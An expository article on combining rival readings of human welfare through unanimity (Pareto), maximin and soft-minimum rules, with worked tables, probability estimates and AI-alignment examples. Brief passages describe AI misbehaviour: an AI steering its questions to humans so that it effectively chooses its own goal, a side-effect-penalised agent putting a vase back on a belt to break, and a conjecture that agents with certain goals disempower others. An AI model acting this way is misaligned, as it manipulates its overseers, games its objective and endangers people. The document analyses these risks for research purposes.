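# Worst-case and Pareto rules for combining rival readings of human welfare

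## How one idea of welfare comes to have several readings

Human welfare, also called well-being, is whatever makes a person's life go well for that person. People who set out to raise it, whether they run a health ministry or train an AI system, can often avoid defining it, because the things they might mean by it tend to rise and fall together. People in good health, with friends and work they like, mostly enjoy their days, approve of their lives and have got much of what they wanted. Different readings of welfare conflict when an action raises some of these things and lowers others. A decision maker can then follow one reading, average several, or look for an option that is acceptable on all of them. Worst-case and Pareto rules take the last approach. A worst-case rule judges each option by the reading on which it does worst. A Pareto rule permits a change only if it is a loss on no reading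 and a gain on at least one.

Worst-case and Pareto rules can be applied only if each reading is definite enough to compare outcomes. A *candidate* is one plausible reading of human welfare, written as a function that scores outcomes. The *baseline* is the outcome we compare a change against, often the present state or what would happen if nobody acted.

### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. One of these, hedonism, holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates an awkward result of this measure with a barely sentient oyster. If the oyster lived long enough, its faint pleasures would add up to a better life than eighty fulfilling years of human life. Robert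 Nozick's experience machine is the better-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give a person any experiences they liked, indistinguishable from real ones, for the rest of their life. A hedonist has to say that plugging in makes life go better, but most people recoil from it.

They usually say they want to do things in the real world. This leads to desire theories, on which a life goes well when the person's desires come true, whether or not the person feels satisfied. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest, not merely to believe they have. But fulfilling some desires seems to do a person no good. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes terrible withdrawal pains, so an addict with a steady supply fulfils a strong desire every day. Desire theorists respond by counting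 only some desires, such as those a well-informed person would have or those about the shape of one's life as a whole.

Objective list theories hold that some things are good for a person even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. The usual entries are success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health. Critics ask what these entries have in common. A shared feature could replace the list, but without one it is hard to say why the list includes these things and not others.

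Life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, gets less attention from philosophers and far more from statisticians. One could treat it as a separate theory or as a desire theory that counts only desires about one's whole life. According to the OECD, close to 90% of its member states collect data on it in national household surveys. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) used a typical question in 22 countries: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. But there is no single agreed measure. The same survey also asked how happy people usually feel, and which step they are on of a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. The OECD recommends the satisfaction question, while the *World Happiness Report* relies on the ladder.

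### How closely the readings agree in ordinary life

The choice of theory hardly matters for many lives. As the Happier Lives Institute notes, someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high well-being on every plausible view. Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) measured this agreement in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, using online questionnaires with samples of 504, 303 and 406 people, mostly in Britain and the United States. Separate scales covered moods, life satisfaction, fulfilled desires, eudaimonia (flourishing, such as having realized one's creative or intellectual potential) and what they called Rich and Sexy well-being, meaning wealth, looks, sex and status. For the desire scale, people named the six things they most wanted in life and rated how far they were fulfilling each.

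After a correction for measurement error, mood and life satisfaction correlated at 0.79, life satisfaction and fulfilled desires at 0.77, and mood and eudaimonia at 0.62. The lowest correlation was 0.50, between mood and the Rich and Sexy scale. These correlations are high for psychology, but even at 0.79, one measure leaves more than a third of the variation in the other unexplained. The measures also correlate differently with other variables. Open-mindedness correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but only 0.12 with mood, and in other research, a high income improved life satisfaction more than it improved how people felt from moment to moment.

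The figures may overstate the agreement. People rated themselves on every scale, including the supposedly objective ones, and Margolis and colleagues point out that a generally upbeat person may give high answers throughout. They give plausible examples of divergence: an underachieving sitcom enthusiast who has a good time, a self-flagellating monk who is content with a painful life, and a beloved genius tormented by the gap between her work and her hopes for it. A correlation across people as they now live is also poor evidence of what would happen if somebody tried hard to raise one of the measures. For example, moods and friendships could go together in every survey and still diverge within a year of a new drug's arrival.

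### Splintering

A concept splinters when the features it combines no longer occur together in new situations. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay accompanied it. Surgeons later learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient recover soon afterwards, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

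Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that paper and formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the idea to happiness in *Reward splintering for AI design*. On Armstrong's account, "happiness" is a label for a bundle of correlated features: a feeling of joy or contentment, certain chemicals in the brain, genuine smiles, the answer "I am happy" in a survey. The bundle also includes features so constant that they usually go unmentioned, such as being a living creature with a continuous identity. Any of these can be absent. People with frozen face muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. A program that prints "I am happy" forever has only the survey answer. People with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, are a harder case, which Armstrong treats as a judgement call.

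If we only want to describe the world, we can draw the boundary of "happiness" wherever it is useful. The boundary matters much more when happiness is a goal, because if we then decide that people with amnesia lack "true happiness", we permit an AI system to sacrifice their happiness for other goals.

Armstrong shows how this could arise in training. An AI interacts with people one at a time, and afterwards each clicks to say that they are happy or disappointed with the interaction. The reward function, the function whose score the system learns to raise, is at first simply the click. Later the AI starts to track whether people smile, goes back over its data and finds that smiles and clicks match almost perfectly. Suppose the match is exact, and write each as 1 or 0. Then every function of the form

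R = λ × click + (1 − λ) × smile

fits the training data equally well, whatever λ is, because λ drops out wherever click and smile are equal. More data of the same sort will not settle it. So far there is no harm done, since whatever raises one raises the other. The reward itself splinters when the AI meets someone who smiles and leaves without filling out the survey. That person has click 0 and smile 1, so the functions that agreed on everything now give scores anywhere from 0 to 1. Bored people who click at random cause the opposite problem. The inner feeling, which is presumably what the designers cared about, may part from both.

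An AI that serves as both police officer and social worker may have trained on situations where the law was at stake and on others where someone's happiness was, but never on one where the two conflicted. It then has no evidence about how to trade them off. Sometimes an AI's own actions can split one idea into several readings. The law is fixed during training, but a powerful AI might be able to change it, and "enforce the law" means something quite different to an agent that can choose the laws. Armstrong suggests extra caution in such cases.

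Armstrong also sketches a measure of how badly a reward has splintered. Give each reward function Rᵢ a weight Fᵢ, larger the better it matches the labelled data and the simpler it is to express. Let V(R) be the highest expected score by R that the AI could reach if it did nothing but maximize R. With weights that sum to 1, one can write the measure as

Σ Fᵢ V(Rᵢ) − V(Σ Fᵢ Rᵢ).

The first term uses the best policy for each reward function separately, while the second uses the single policy that is best for their weighted mix. No policy can score higher on a reward function than that function's best policy, so the difference between the terms is never negative. It is zero when one policy is best for every function. If the difference exceeds some threshold, the AI concludes that its reward has splintered.

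### A conservative mix

When the readings conflict, the AI could ask people, ideally with questions that distinguish between reward functions that fit the data well but cannot all be maximized together. Reflection also helps, because we value happiness as an interior state, so when smiles and feelings don't match, the feelings should take priority. Both methods have limits. People may have no settled view about the new situation, and a sufficiently capable system could predict how they would answer each question. By choosing what to ask, it would come close to choosing its own goal and getting humans to approve it.

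Armstrong's other answer, where several extensions of a value remain defensible, is to accept that and take "a conservative mix of them all". Because human value is fragile, the AI should start with a deliberately over-conservative method, such as a smooth minimum, which gives most weight to the lowest scores. It should then develop a method that better fits human preferences as it learns more about them.

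In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong conceded that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method". The argument that it will work relies on diminishing returns. Hardly anyone could say how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of the answers people might give lead neither to a world without art nor to a world without people, so a compromise between them loses little. The argument fails when values are directly opposed. A goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, since one can have more of both, but a goal that counts extreme suffering as good doesn't. The result therefore depends heavily on which candidates are included.

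### Four candidates and four options

In an invented example, a government can leave things as they are, give everyone a mood drug, build clinics or extend schooling. Each outcome gets a score under each of four rival readings of welfare, and higher scores are better. For now, one point counts the same on every scale.

| Option | Pleasure | Life satisfaction | Fulfilled desires | Objective goods | Equal-weight average |
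|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state (baseline) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mood drug | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Clinics | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Schooling | 4.9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7.725 |

The drug makes people feel wonderful and approve of their lives, but their friendships and learning decline. Schooling gives people much more of what they want and of what is on the objective list, but makes their days slightly duller. Clinics improve welfare a little on every reading.

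A government that followed pleasure alone would choose the drug, and so would one that followed life satisfaction (9 against 8 for schooling). Schooling scores highest on fulfilled desires and on objective goods, and clinics don't rank first on any reading. Schooling also has the highest equal-weight average, at (4.9 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 7.725.

Armstrong's measure reflects the split. If the only options were the present state and clinics, clinics would score highest under all four candidates and the measure would be 6 − 6 = 0. With the drug and the schooling programme added, the highest scores under each candidate average (10 + 9 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 9.25, while the best single option for the equal-weight mix scores 7.725. The measure rises to 9.25 − 7.725 = 1.525 because of the new options, without any change in anyone's idea of welfare.

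How conservative a mix has to be is a further question. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested, as one example, adding the logarithms of the scores, which penalizes very low ones. The drug ranks above clinics under the average, but adding natural logarithms puts it below them (6.80 against 7.17) because it scores only 2 for objective goods. Schooling still comes first, at 8.06, even though it leaves people with slightly less pleasure than they have now.

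Stricter rules treat that small loss differently. The unanimity rule permits a change only if it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it lowers no candidate's score relative to the baseline and raises at least one. Maximin picks the option whose lowest candidate score is highest. A soft minimum, the smooth version of maximin, gives most weight to the lowest scores and some to the rest. A dashboard shows the four scores side by side without a total and leaves the decision to the reader.

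## Acting only when every candidate agrees, and how often that permits action

Write the candidates as functions u₁ to uₙ, the baseline as b and the outcome of a proposed change as x. The unanimity rule permits the change if and only if

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(b) for every i, and uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(b) for at least one i.

Of the government's options, only the clinics pass, since they raise all four scores from 5 to 6. The mood drug fails because the score for objective goods falls from 5 to 2. Schooling fails because the score for pleasure falls from 5 to 4.9, even though the other three scores rise by three or four points. The sizes of gains and losses don't matter under this rule, so a lower score on any one candidate is enough to rule out an option.

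Because the sizes of gains and losses don't matter, the rule needs only each candidate's ranking of outcomes. If someone reports pleasure in smaller units, so that every pleasure score is ten times as high, the clinics still raise pleasure (from 50 to 60), schooling still lowers it (from 50 to 49), and the verdicts stay the same. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the outcomes in order. Rescaling can, however, change a ranking based on averages. With pleasure multiplied by ten, the drug's equal-weight average becomes (100 + 9 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 29, against 19.5 for clinics and 18.75 for schooling, so the drug moves from second place to first. If outcomes are uncertain, the rule also needs each candidate's ranking of gambles, but it still doesn't require comparing a point of pleasure with a point of life satisfaction.

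That comparison is notoriously hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the same difficulty for rival moral theories. To average over them, we must know how a difference on one theory compares with a difference on another, and it is unclear what could make such a comparison true when at least one of the theories is false. Some theories also only rank options, so they give no amounts to compare. The unanimity rule avoids both problems.

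A Pareto improvement is better than one particular outcome, the baseline, while a Pareto optimum is an outcome on which no available option is a Pareto improvement. The drug, the clinics and schooling are all Pareto optima, since moving from any of them to another lowers some score. The present state is not, because the clinics improve on it. An outcome can therefore be a Pareto optimum and still be much worse than the baseline on some reading, as the drug is. A half-size clinic programme that raised every score to 5.5 would be a Pareto improvement, but not an optimum while the full programme was available. The unanimity rule permits both programmes and gives no way to choose between them.

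### The dominance argument

A person is morally uncertain when they don't know which moral view is right. The philosopher Krister Bykvist imagines a morally uncertain diner choosing between meat and vegetables. The diner takes seriously both common-sense morality, which permits either dish, and vegetarianism, which forbids factory-farmed meat. It seems reasonable to order the vegetables because they dominate the meat, meaning that they are at least as good on every view and better on one. The diner therefore doesn't have to compare how much is at stake on each view. Similarly, giving to an effective charity is the safe choice if you think it may be required and are sure it is at least allowed.

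The argument no longer applies if one of the views ranks the options the other way. If the diner hates the vegetarian dish and gives some credence to ethical egoism, on which people ought to look after themselves, ordering it might be wrong too. On a view that counts every additional life worth living as a gain, buying meat could also be the better choice if the animals live well enough, because farmers would breed more of them.

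Bykvist gives an example in which two theories of welfare disagree about whether a trip to a museum or a spa is better. The museum gives a higher pleasure, and the spa a slightly more intense lower one. On John Stuart Mill's hedonism, which takes the quality of pleasures into account, the museum scores 10 and the spa 2. On a purely quantitative hedonism, the museum scores 4 and the spa 5, so neither option dominates. With equal confidence in the two theories, Bykvist would choose the museum because its 8-point advantage on the first outweighs the spa's 1-point advantage on the second, but this trade-off requires a common scale.

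The dominance argument gives a reason to do what every view favours. The unanimity rule also forbids everything else, so one can accept the restaurant argument and still reject the rule. Some proposed methods violate even the weaker principle. *Accounting for Context* (2026) considers AI systems that adjust their confidence in ethical theories to the context, and proves that one class of such methods violates a weak Pareto principle, which requires respect for unanimous verdicts.

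### Bewley's inertia

When no option dominates, one possibility is to keep the status quo. The economist Truman Bewley built a theory of choice around this idea in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). Standard theories assume complete preferences, meaning that given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Bewley dropped this assumption and added inertia, meaning that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. The title refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't.

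Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state Bewley's rule formally. The person has one utility function u and a set C of probability distributions, each of them a different theory about the world. They choose a new option f over the status quo g if and only if

E_μ[u(f)] > E_μ[u(g)] for every μ in C,

where E_μ is the expected value according to the theory μ.

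For example, suppose a bet pays 3 if it rains and costs 2 if it doesn't, and under the person's theories the chance of rain, p, ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected gain is 5p − 2, which runs from −0.5 to 1, so the person declines. They also decline the opposite bet, which costs 3 if it rains and pays 2 if it doesn't, because its expected gain runs from 0.5 down to −1. Someone with a single estimate of p would take one of the bets unless that estimate was exactly 0.4. Bewley's person isn't indifferent between betting and declining. If they were, an extra 0.1 on either bet, whether or not it rains, would make them take it. But the first bet's expected gain would then run from −0.4 to 1.1, and they would still decline.

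Bewley's agent has one utility function and many probability distributions. The government in our example has many utility functions, because it knows what the drug and the clinics would do but not which reading of welfare is right. The form of the rule hardly changes, though Bewley requires a strict gain on every theory, while the unanimity rule lets some scores stay the same. The larger difference is that inertia could last in our setting, because data may never show whether pleasure or fulfilled desires make a life go well. In Bewley's setting it can be temporary, since weather records will in time narrow the range for rain.

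*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) treats each probability distribution as an expert's opinion, so it calls Bewley's criterion the unanimity rule. If a choice passes, the decision maker can defend it to anyone who holds one of these opinions, which is a good property for a public policy to have. The rule leaves some options unranked, and maximin is one way to complete the ranking. Echenique and colleagues propose a more cautious criterion, which requires the new option's worst evaluation to be higher than the status quo's best. Clinics would pass this test, because their worst score is 6 and the status quo's best is 5. But a change that raised two candidates' scores from 9 and 2 to 10 and 3 would fail, because the new worst score of 3 is below the old best of 9. The test also compares one candidate's score with another's, so it loses the main advantage of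 unanimity, which is that it needs no such comparison.

The status quo may deserve this privilege because a default can carry information, as Gilboa and Wang (2017) suggest in *On Deciding When to Decide*. An employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension may do well to accept the figure already on the form, if a benevolent administration chose it to suit most people. This supports keeping arrangements that somebody chose carefully more than those that arose by accident. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that a society that defers to the status quo may never learn the merits of innovations. Manski explores adaptive diversification, in which a society tries several treatments at once and changes the share of people who receive each as it learns. A trial of the schooling programme could show how much pleasure people lose, but not how much that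 pleasure matters.

### Partial orders for AI systems

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. He starts from population ethics, where Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of possible populations implies at least one conclusion that most people find unacceptable, such as that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The proofs construct a cycle. One plausible principle requires that a second world be at least as good as the first, another requires that a third be at least as good as the second, and so on, until a final principle requires that the first world be better than the last world.

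A system that gives every world a single score ranks each world against every other, so it must break one of the principles. Learning the scores from human feedback doesn't change this. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts are likely between other objectives, including different notions of well-being.

The proposed solution is a partial order, in which two worlds can be incomparable as well as better, worse or equal. Requiring unanimity among candidates produces such an order. Escaping a cycle requires at least two of its pairs of worlds to be incomparable. If only one were, the rankings of the other pairs would determine its ranking by transitivity. An alternative is to give each comparison a probability, but some conflict remains. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the n principles in an n-step cycle, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and the largest is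 at least 1/n.

Eckersley admits that the main difficulty with partial orders is knowing what an agent should do when its options are incomparable. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, or treat the options as equally good, but none of these is ideal. More broadly, Eckersley hopes that uncertain objectives make powerful systems safer. He conjectures, without proof, that agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

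*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a different reason to let options be incomparable. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and people usually have to choose one. Consider someone who cares about both pleasure and objective goods and must choose between the drug (10 and 2) and the clinics (6 and 6). With a weight w on pleasure and 1 − w on objective goods, the drug scores 2 + 8w and the clinics score 6, so the drug wins when w is above one half. If the person's implicit weight wavers around one half, they will choose the drug on some days and the clinics on others, and a learning system will treat these reversals as errors.

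In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, a robot helping a human can act at once, do nothing or defer to the human. If the robot is certain of the human's utilities but thinks the human makes errors, it never defers. If the human can instead report that two options are incomparable, and is otherwise rational, deferring is never dominated. If the human does make errors, this is no longer guaranteed, and whether the robot should defer depends on the case.

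### Which baseline

The baseline could be the present state, the outcome if nobody acted, or the expected trend. AI researchers have compared such baselines in work on side effects, the unwanted changes a system causes while doing its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used simple grid worlds to test penalties for departing from a baseline. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. When the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, sets this baseline aside because the resulting stagnation seems undesirable.

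An inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the dish anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the last step only, which removes the reason to put the vase back. In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the states are compared, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by simulating later steps.

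These penalties apply to good changes as well as bad ones. The unanimity rule counts only losses, so it gives no reason to put the vase back. But the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline still matters. Suppose a programme raises pleasure from 5 to 9. If the baseline stays at 5, a later change can lower pleasure to 5.1 and still pass. If the baseline moves up to 9, the gain is protected, but any later reform that lowers pleasure even slightly fails, so each gain makes later reforms harder to pass.

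The future without action is also uncertain. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out that in a random or chaotic environment, inaction leads to a distribution of outcomes. We can use its average, the expected trend, or compare the distributions themselves. The table below applies five baselines to the government's options and leaves the options' own scores unchanged to isolate the effect of the baseline.

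| Baseline | Scores (pleasure, satisfaction, desires, objective goods) | Mood drug | Clinics | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 5, 5, 5, 5 | fails | passes | fails |
| Inaction, pleasure slowly declines | 4.8, 5, 5, 5 | fails | passes | passes |
| Inaction, steady growth | 6.2, 6.2, 6.2, 6.2 | fails | fails | fails |
| Inaction, collapse | 2, 2, 2, 2 | passes | passes | passes |
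| Expected trend: collapse with probability ¼, otherwise growth | 5.15, 5.15, 5.15, 5.15 | fails | passes | fails |

If one score is forecast to fall by 0.2 without intervention, that is enough for the rule to permit schooling. If the forecast is a collapse, the rule permits even the drug. Whoever makes the forecast therefore has a lot of power over what the rule permits, and someone who wants fewer limits on what they can do has a motive to predict disaster.

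### How often every candidate gains

The charge of paralysis is that a rule this strict forbids almost everything. How far this is true depends on how many candidates there are and how closely their scores move together. Suppose a random change helps each of n candidates with probability one half and otherwise hurts it. If the effects are independent, all n gain with probability

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 1/2ⁿ.

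Now suppose the effects X₁ to Xₙ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation one half. We can build such variables from n + 1 independent standard normal variables Z₀ to Zₙ by setting

Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀) / √2.

Each Xᵢ has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Any two of them share only Z₀, so their covariance is ½. All the Xᵢ are positive exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the n + 1 draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that all the Xᵢ are positive is 1/(n + 1).

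| Number of candidates | All gain, independent effects | All gain, pairwise correlation ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/3 ≈ 33% |
| 4 | 1/16 ≈ 6.3% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1% | 1/11 ≈ 9.1% |
| 31 | about 1 in 2.1 billion | 1/32 ≈ 3.1% |

With independent effects, the rule is hopeless for 31 candidates. With correlated effects, it permits about one random change in 32. Even weak correlation helps. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-$k$-CSP* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, proves a lower bound for jointly normal variables with any correlations. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, the bound is

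2⁻ⁿ × exp((n − s)/π), with s = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For ten candidates and a correlation of 0.2, s is about 3.57, and the chance that all of them agree is at least 7.7 times what it would be if they were independent. When the correlation is above one half, the chance falls slowly as candidates are added. The bounds in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) imply that it shrinks roughly as n^(1 − 1/ρ), where n is the number of candidates and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.79, the figure for mood and life satisfaction, having ten times as many candidates would cut the chance only by about half.

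Margolis and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.50 between all pairs of their five measures of well-being. If the effects of policies were jointly normal and at least this strongly correlated, a random policy would raise all five measures with probability at least 1/6, because increasing a correlation between normal variables never makes it less likely that all of them are positive. But those correlations are across people, and a policy could raise some measures while lowering others. For two candidates, the chance that a policy raises both is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π, which falls to 1/6 when the correlation is −½ and to zero when the two are exact opposites. Splintering can lead to negative correlations like these, so the rule is likely to be most restrictive in the unfamiliar situations it is meant for.

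On the other hand, policymakers don't choose proposals at random. If each proposal improved welfare under each of ten candidate readings with probability 0.9, independently, about 35% would pass. A government can also keep examining proposals until one passes. With ten candidates and a correlation of one half between the effects, this would take 11 random proposals on average, compared with 1,024 if the effects were independent.

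Suppose a policy has many adjustable parts, such as tax rates and budgets, and each candidate's gradient lists how its score responds to a small change in each part. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, either some small adjustment raises every score, or the gradients cancel out when added with suitable weights, none of them negative and at least one positive. If they don't cancel, a designer who knows the gradients can find a unanimous gain, even if a random change would rarely produce one. At a Pareto optimum, where every further gain on one reading brings a loss on another, the gradients do cancel. Once such a policy is the baseline, the unanimity rule forbids every further change, even one that would bring large gains on most readings and a tiny loss on one.

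### Bundling, tolerance and near-unanimity

One way to fix this is to judge packages of measures instead of single measures. Suppose the government could fund a festival scheme that adds 0.2 to pleasure and takes 0.1 from each of the other scores. The scheme fails on its own, and so does schooling, but together they give scores of 5.1, 7.9, 8.9 and 8.9. These are all above 5, so the package passes. Ten measures that can be combined freely give the government 1,023 possible packages to choose from.

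A government that bundles the schooling programme with the festivals has to carry out both, since dropping the festivals later would leave the forbidden programme in place. A package can also include a needless loss and still pass. If the clinics came with a pointless regulation that took 0.9 off every score, they would pass at 5.1 each. Requiring the package to be a Pareto optimum as well would prevent this, because the clinics without the regulation are better on every reading. If the baseline moves after each decision, the order of decisions also matters. Both the clinics and the schooling package pass today, but a government that had already built the clinics could not exchange them for the schooling package, because pleasure would fall from 6 to 5.1.

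Another repair is to tolerate small losses. If a candidate may lose up to 0.1, schooling passes without any festivals. Some tolerance seems necessary in practice, because better forecasts would otherwise make the rule stricter. A rough forecast might show that a new hospital has no effect on pleasure, while a more exact one shows a loss of 0.001, which would be enough to block the hospital. Tolerance requires a meaningful unit for each candidate, but the candidates need not share the same unit.

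Small losses can add up. Fifty changes in a row, each lowering pleasure by 0.1, would take that score from 5 to 0 without ever breaching the limit. If we measure every loss from the original baseline instead, the total can never exceed 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel problem from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting. You believe it is permissible to shoot a deliberate killer but not an innocent skier, and you accept a risk of error below 10%. Each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6%, so you may not shoot both with a single bullet. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. A limit on losses has the same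 defect unless it applies to the whole series of changes.

A third repair is near-unanimity, which permits a change if welfare holds steady or rises on most candidates. Allowing a fall on one candidate in four would permit schooling. It would also permit the mood drug, which leaves fulfilled desires level and lowers only objective goods, though from 5 to 2. Requiring a rise on at least three would rule out the drug, but only because it does nothing for desires. On the probability model above, near-unanimity helps less than one might expect. The chance that welfare rises on at least n − 1 of n candidates is (n + 1)/2ⁿ if effects are independent and 2/(n + 1) if their correlation is one half. For ten candidates, that is about 1.1% and 18%.

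Requiring near-unanimity can also produce cyclic rankings. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) compares two extremes. If every theory in a set must support a preference, the preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), but some options are left unranked. If a single theory is enough, every pair of options has a ranking, but transitivity fails. A rule between these extremes can have both faults. Suppose a government makes four changes, each of which raises the scores on three of the four candidate readings by 0.9 and lowers the fourth by 3.1, with a different score falling each time. A rule that requires gains on three of the four readings would approve every change, but after all four, each score has moved by 3 × 0.9 − 3.1 = −0.4, a loss on every reading. If the rule instead compared each result with the original baseline, the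 second change would fail, because two scores would then be below 5.

### A fallback when candidates disagree

The unanimity rule could also decide the clear cases and leave the rest to another procedure. For systems that assign probabilities to rankings, Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best if it beats the runner-up by some margin, and asking for supervision otherwise. But choosing the option most likely to be best can lead to cycles, as near-unanimity does.

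The fallback would also decide most cases. In the model above, a random change is as likely to lower every candidate as to raise every candidate. With ten candidates and a correlation of one half, they agree about only 2 changes in 11, and the fallback would decide the other 9. If the effects are independent, it would decide about 99.8% of cases. If the fallback is to ask people, they will have a great many questions to answer, and the candidates will have helped mainly by identifying the controversial cases. If it is a weighted average, somebody has to choose the common scale that unanimity was supposed to make unnecessary. If it is to do nothing, the rule will again rarely permit action.

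### Whether inaction is safe

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car on a motorway would probably crash if the system controlling it did nothing. Almost any steering would then count as an improvement on an inaction baseline. A present-state baseline can instead forbid too much. Suppose the government cannot keep things as they are, because all four scores will fall to 4 unless it acts. Inaction is then a loss on every reading, so the rule forbids it. If clinics were not on offer, the rule would forbid the drug and schooling as well, and the government would have no permitted option.

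*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) presents a related argument in ethics that people should do as little as they can. Driving to the supermarket, for example, slightly delays other drivers, which may change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child's actions will affect others, and over the centuries the drive may cause many fatal accidents and prevent about as many. On moral views that give more weight to avoiding harm than to providing benefits, and that treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, the lives saved don't make up for the lives lost, so almost any outing seems wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it as an argument against those views. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

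The unanimity rule also gives losses more weight than gains, and with an inaction baseline it gives doing nothing a special status. But the rule requires agreement only among candidates, and each candidate can score a whole population's expected welfare. If the driver has no more reason to expect deaths than rescues, the unforeseeable effects cancel out in every score and the rule can permit the trip. The paralysis would return if every affected person, or every possible future, had a separate veto.

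Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use it as the baseline instead of inaction, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. For the car, the policy might be to slow down gently and pull over. For a government, it would more naturally be to keep the existing hospitals, schools and pensions running, which already takes a lot of action.

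## Maximizing the lowest score, sharply or smoothly

The unanimity rule can permit several options without ranking them, or permit none. Maximin always produces a ranking. It gives each option x the value

M(x) = min{u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)}

and picks the option with the highest value. The lowest score is 6 for the clinics, 5 for the present state, 4.9 for schooling and 2 for the mood drug, so the government builds the clinics. Maximin also ranks the present state above schooling. It would do so even if schooling scored 900 on fulfilled desires, because the value of schooling depends only on pleasure, its lowest score.

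If every candidate scores x at least as high as y, maximin never ranks y above x. The candidate that gives x its lowest score gives y that score or less, so y's lowest score can't be higher than x's. But maximin doesn't always rank an improvement higher. If the government could add a library to each clinic and raise the score for objective goods from 6 to 8, the lowest score would still be 6, so maximin would rank the clinics equally with or without the libraries.

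Leximin breaks such ties. It sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest and compares the lowest scores, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. The clinics score 6, 6, 6, 6 without libraries and 6, 6, 6, 8 with them, so leximin builds the libraries. It prefers every Pareto improvement, but when the lowest scores differ it is as severe as maximin, ranking four scores of 6 above one score of 5.99 and three of 100.

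### How unanimity leads to the worst case

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) proves a theorem that connects the two rules. As in Bewley's model, the decision maker has one utility function and a set of theories about the world. But she has two sets of preferences. She can defend the first set to anybody, though it may leave many options unranked. The second set guides her choices, so it must rank every option, but it only has to meet a weaker standard, which is that nobody can convince her it is wrong.

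Two conditions connect her defensible preferences to her choices. Consistency requires her to choose in line with any preference she can defend. Caution requires her to regard a certain option as at least as good as an uncertain one, unless every theory rates the uncertain option at least as high. These two conditions and some standard ones, such as transitivity and continuity, hold if and only if her defensible preferences follow unanimity across the theories and her choices follow maximin across the same theories.

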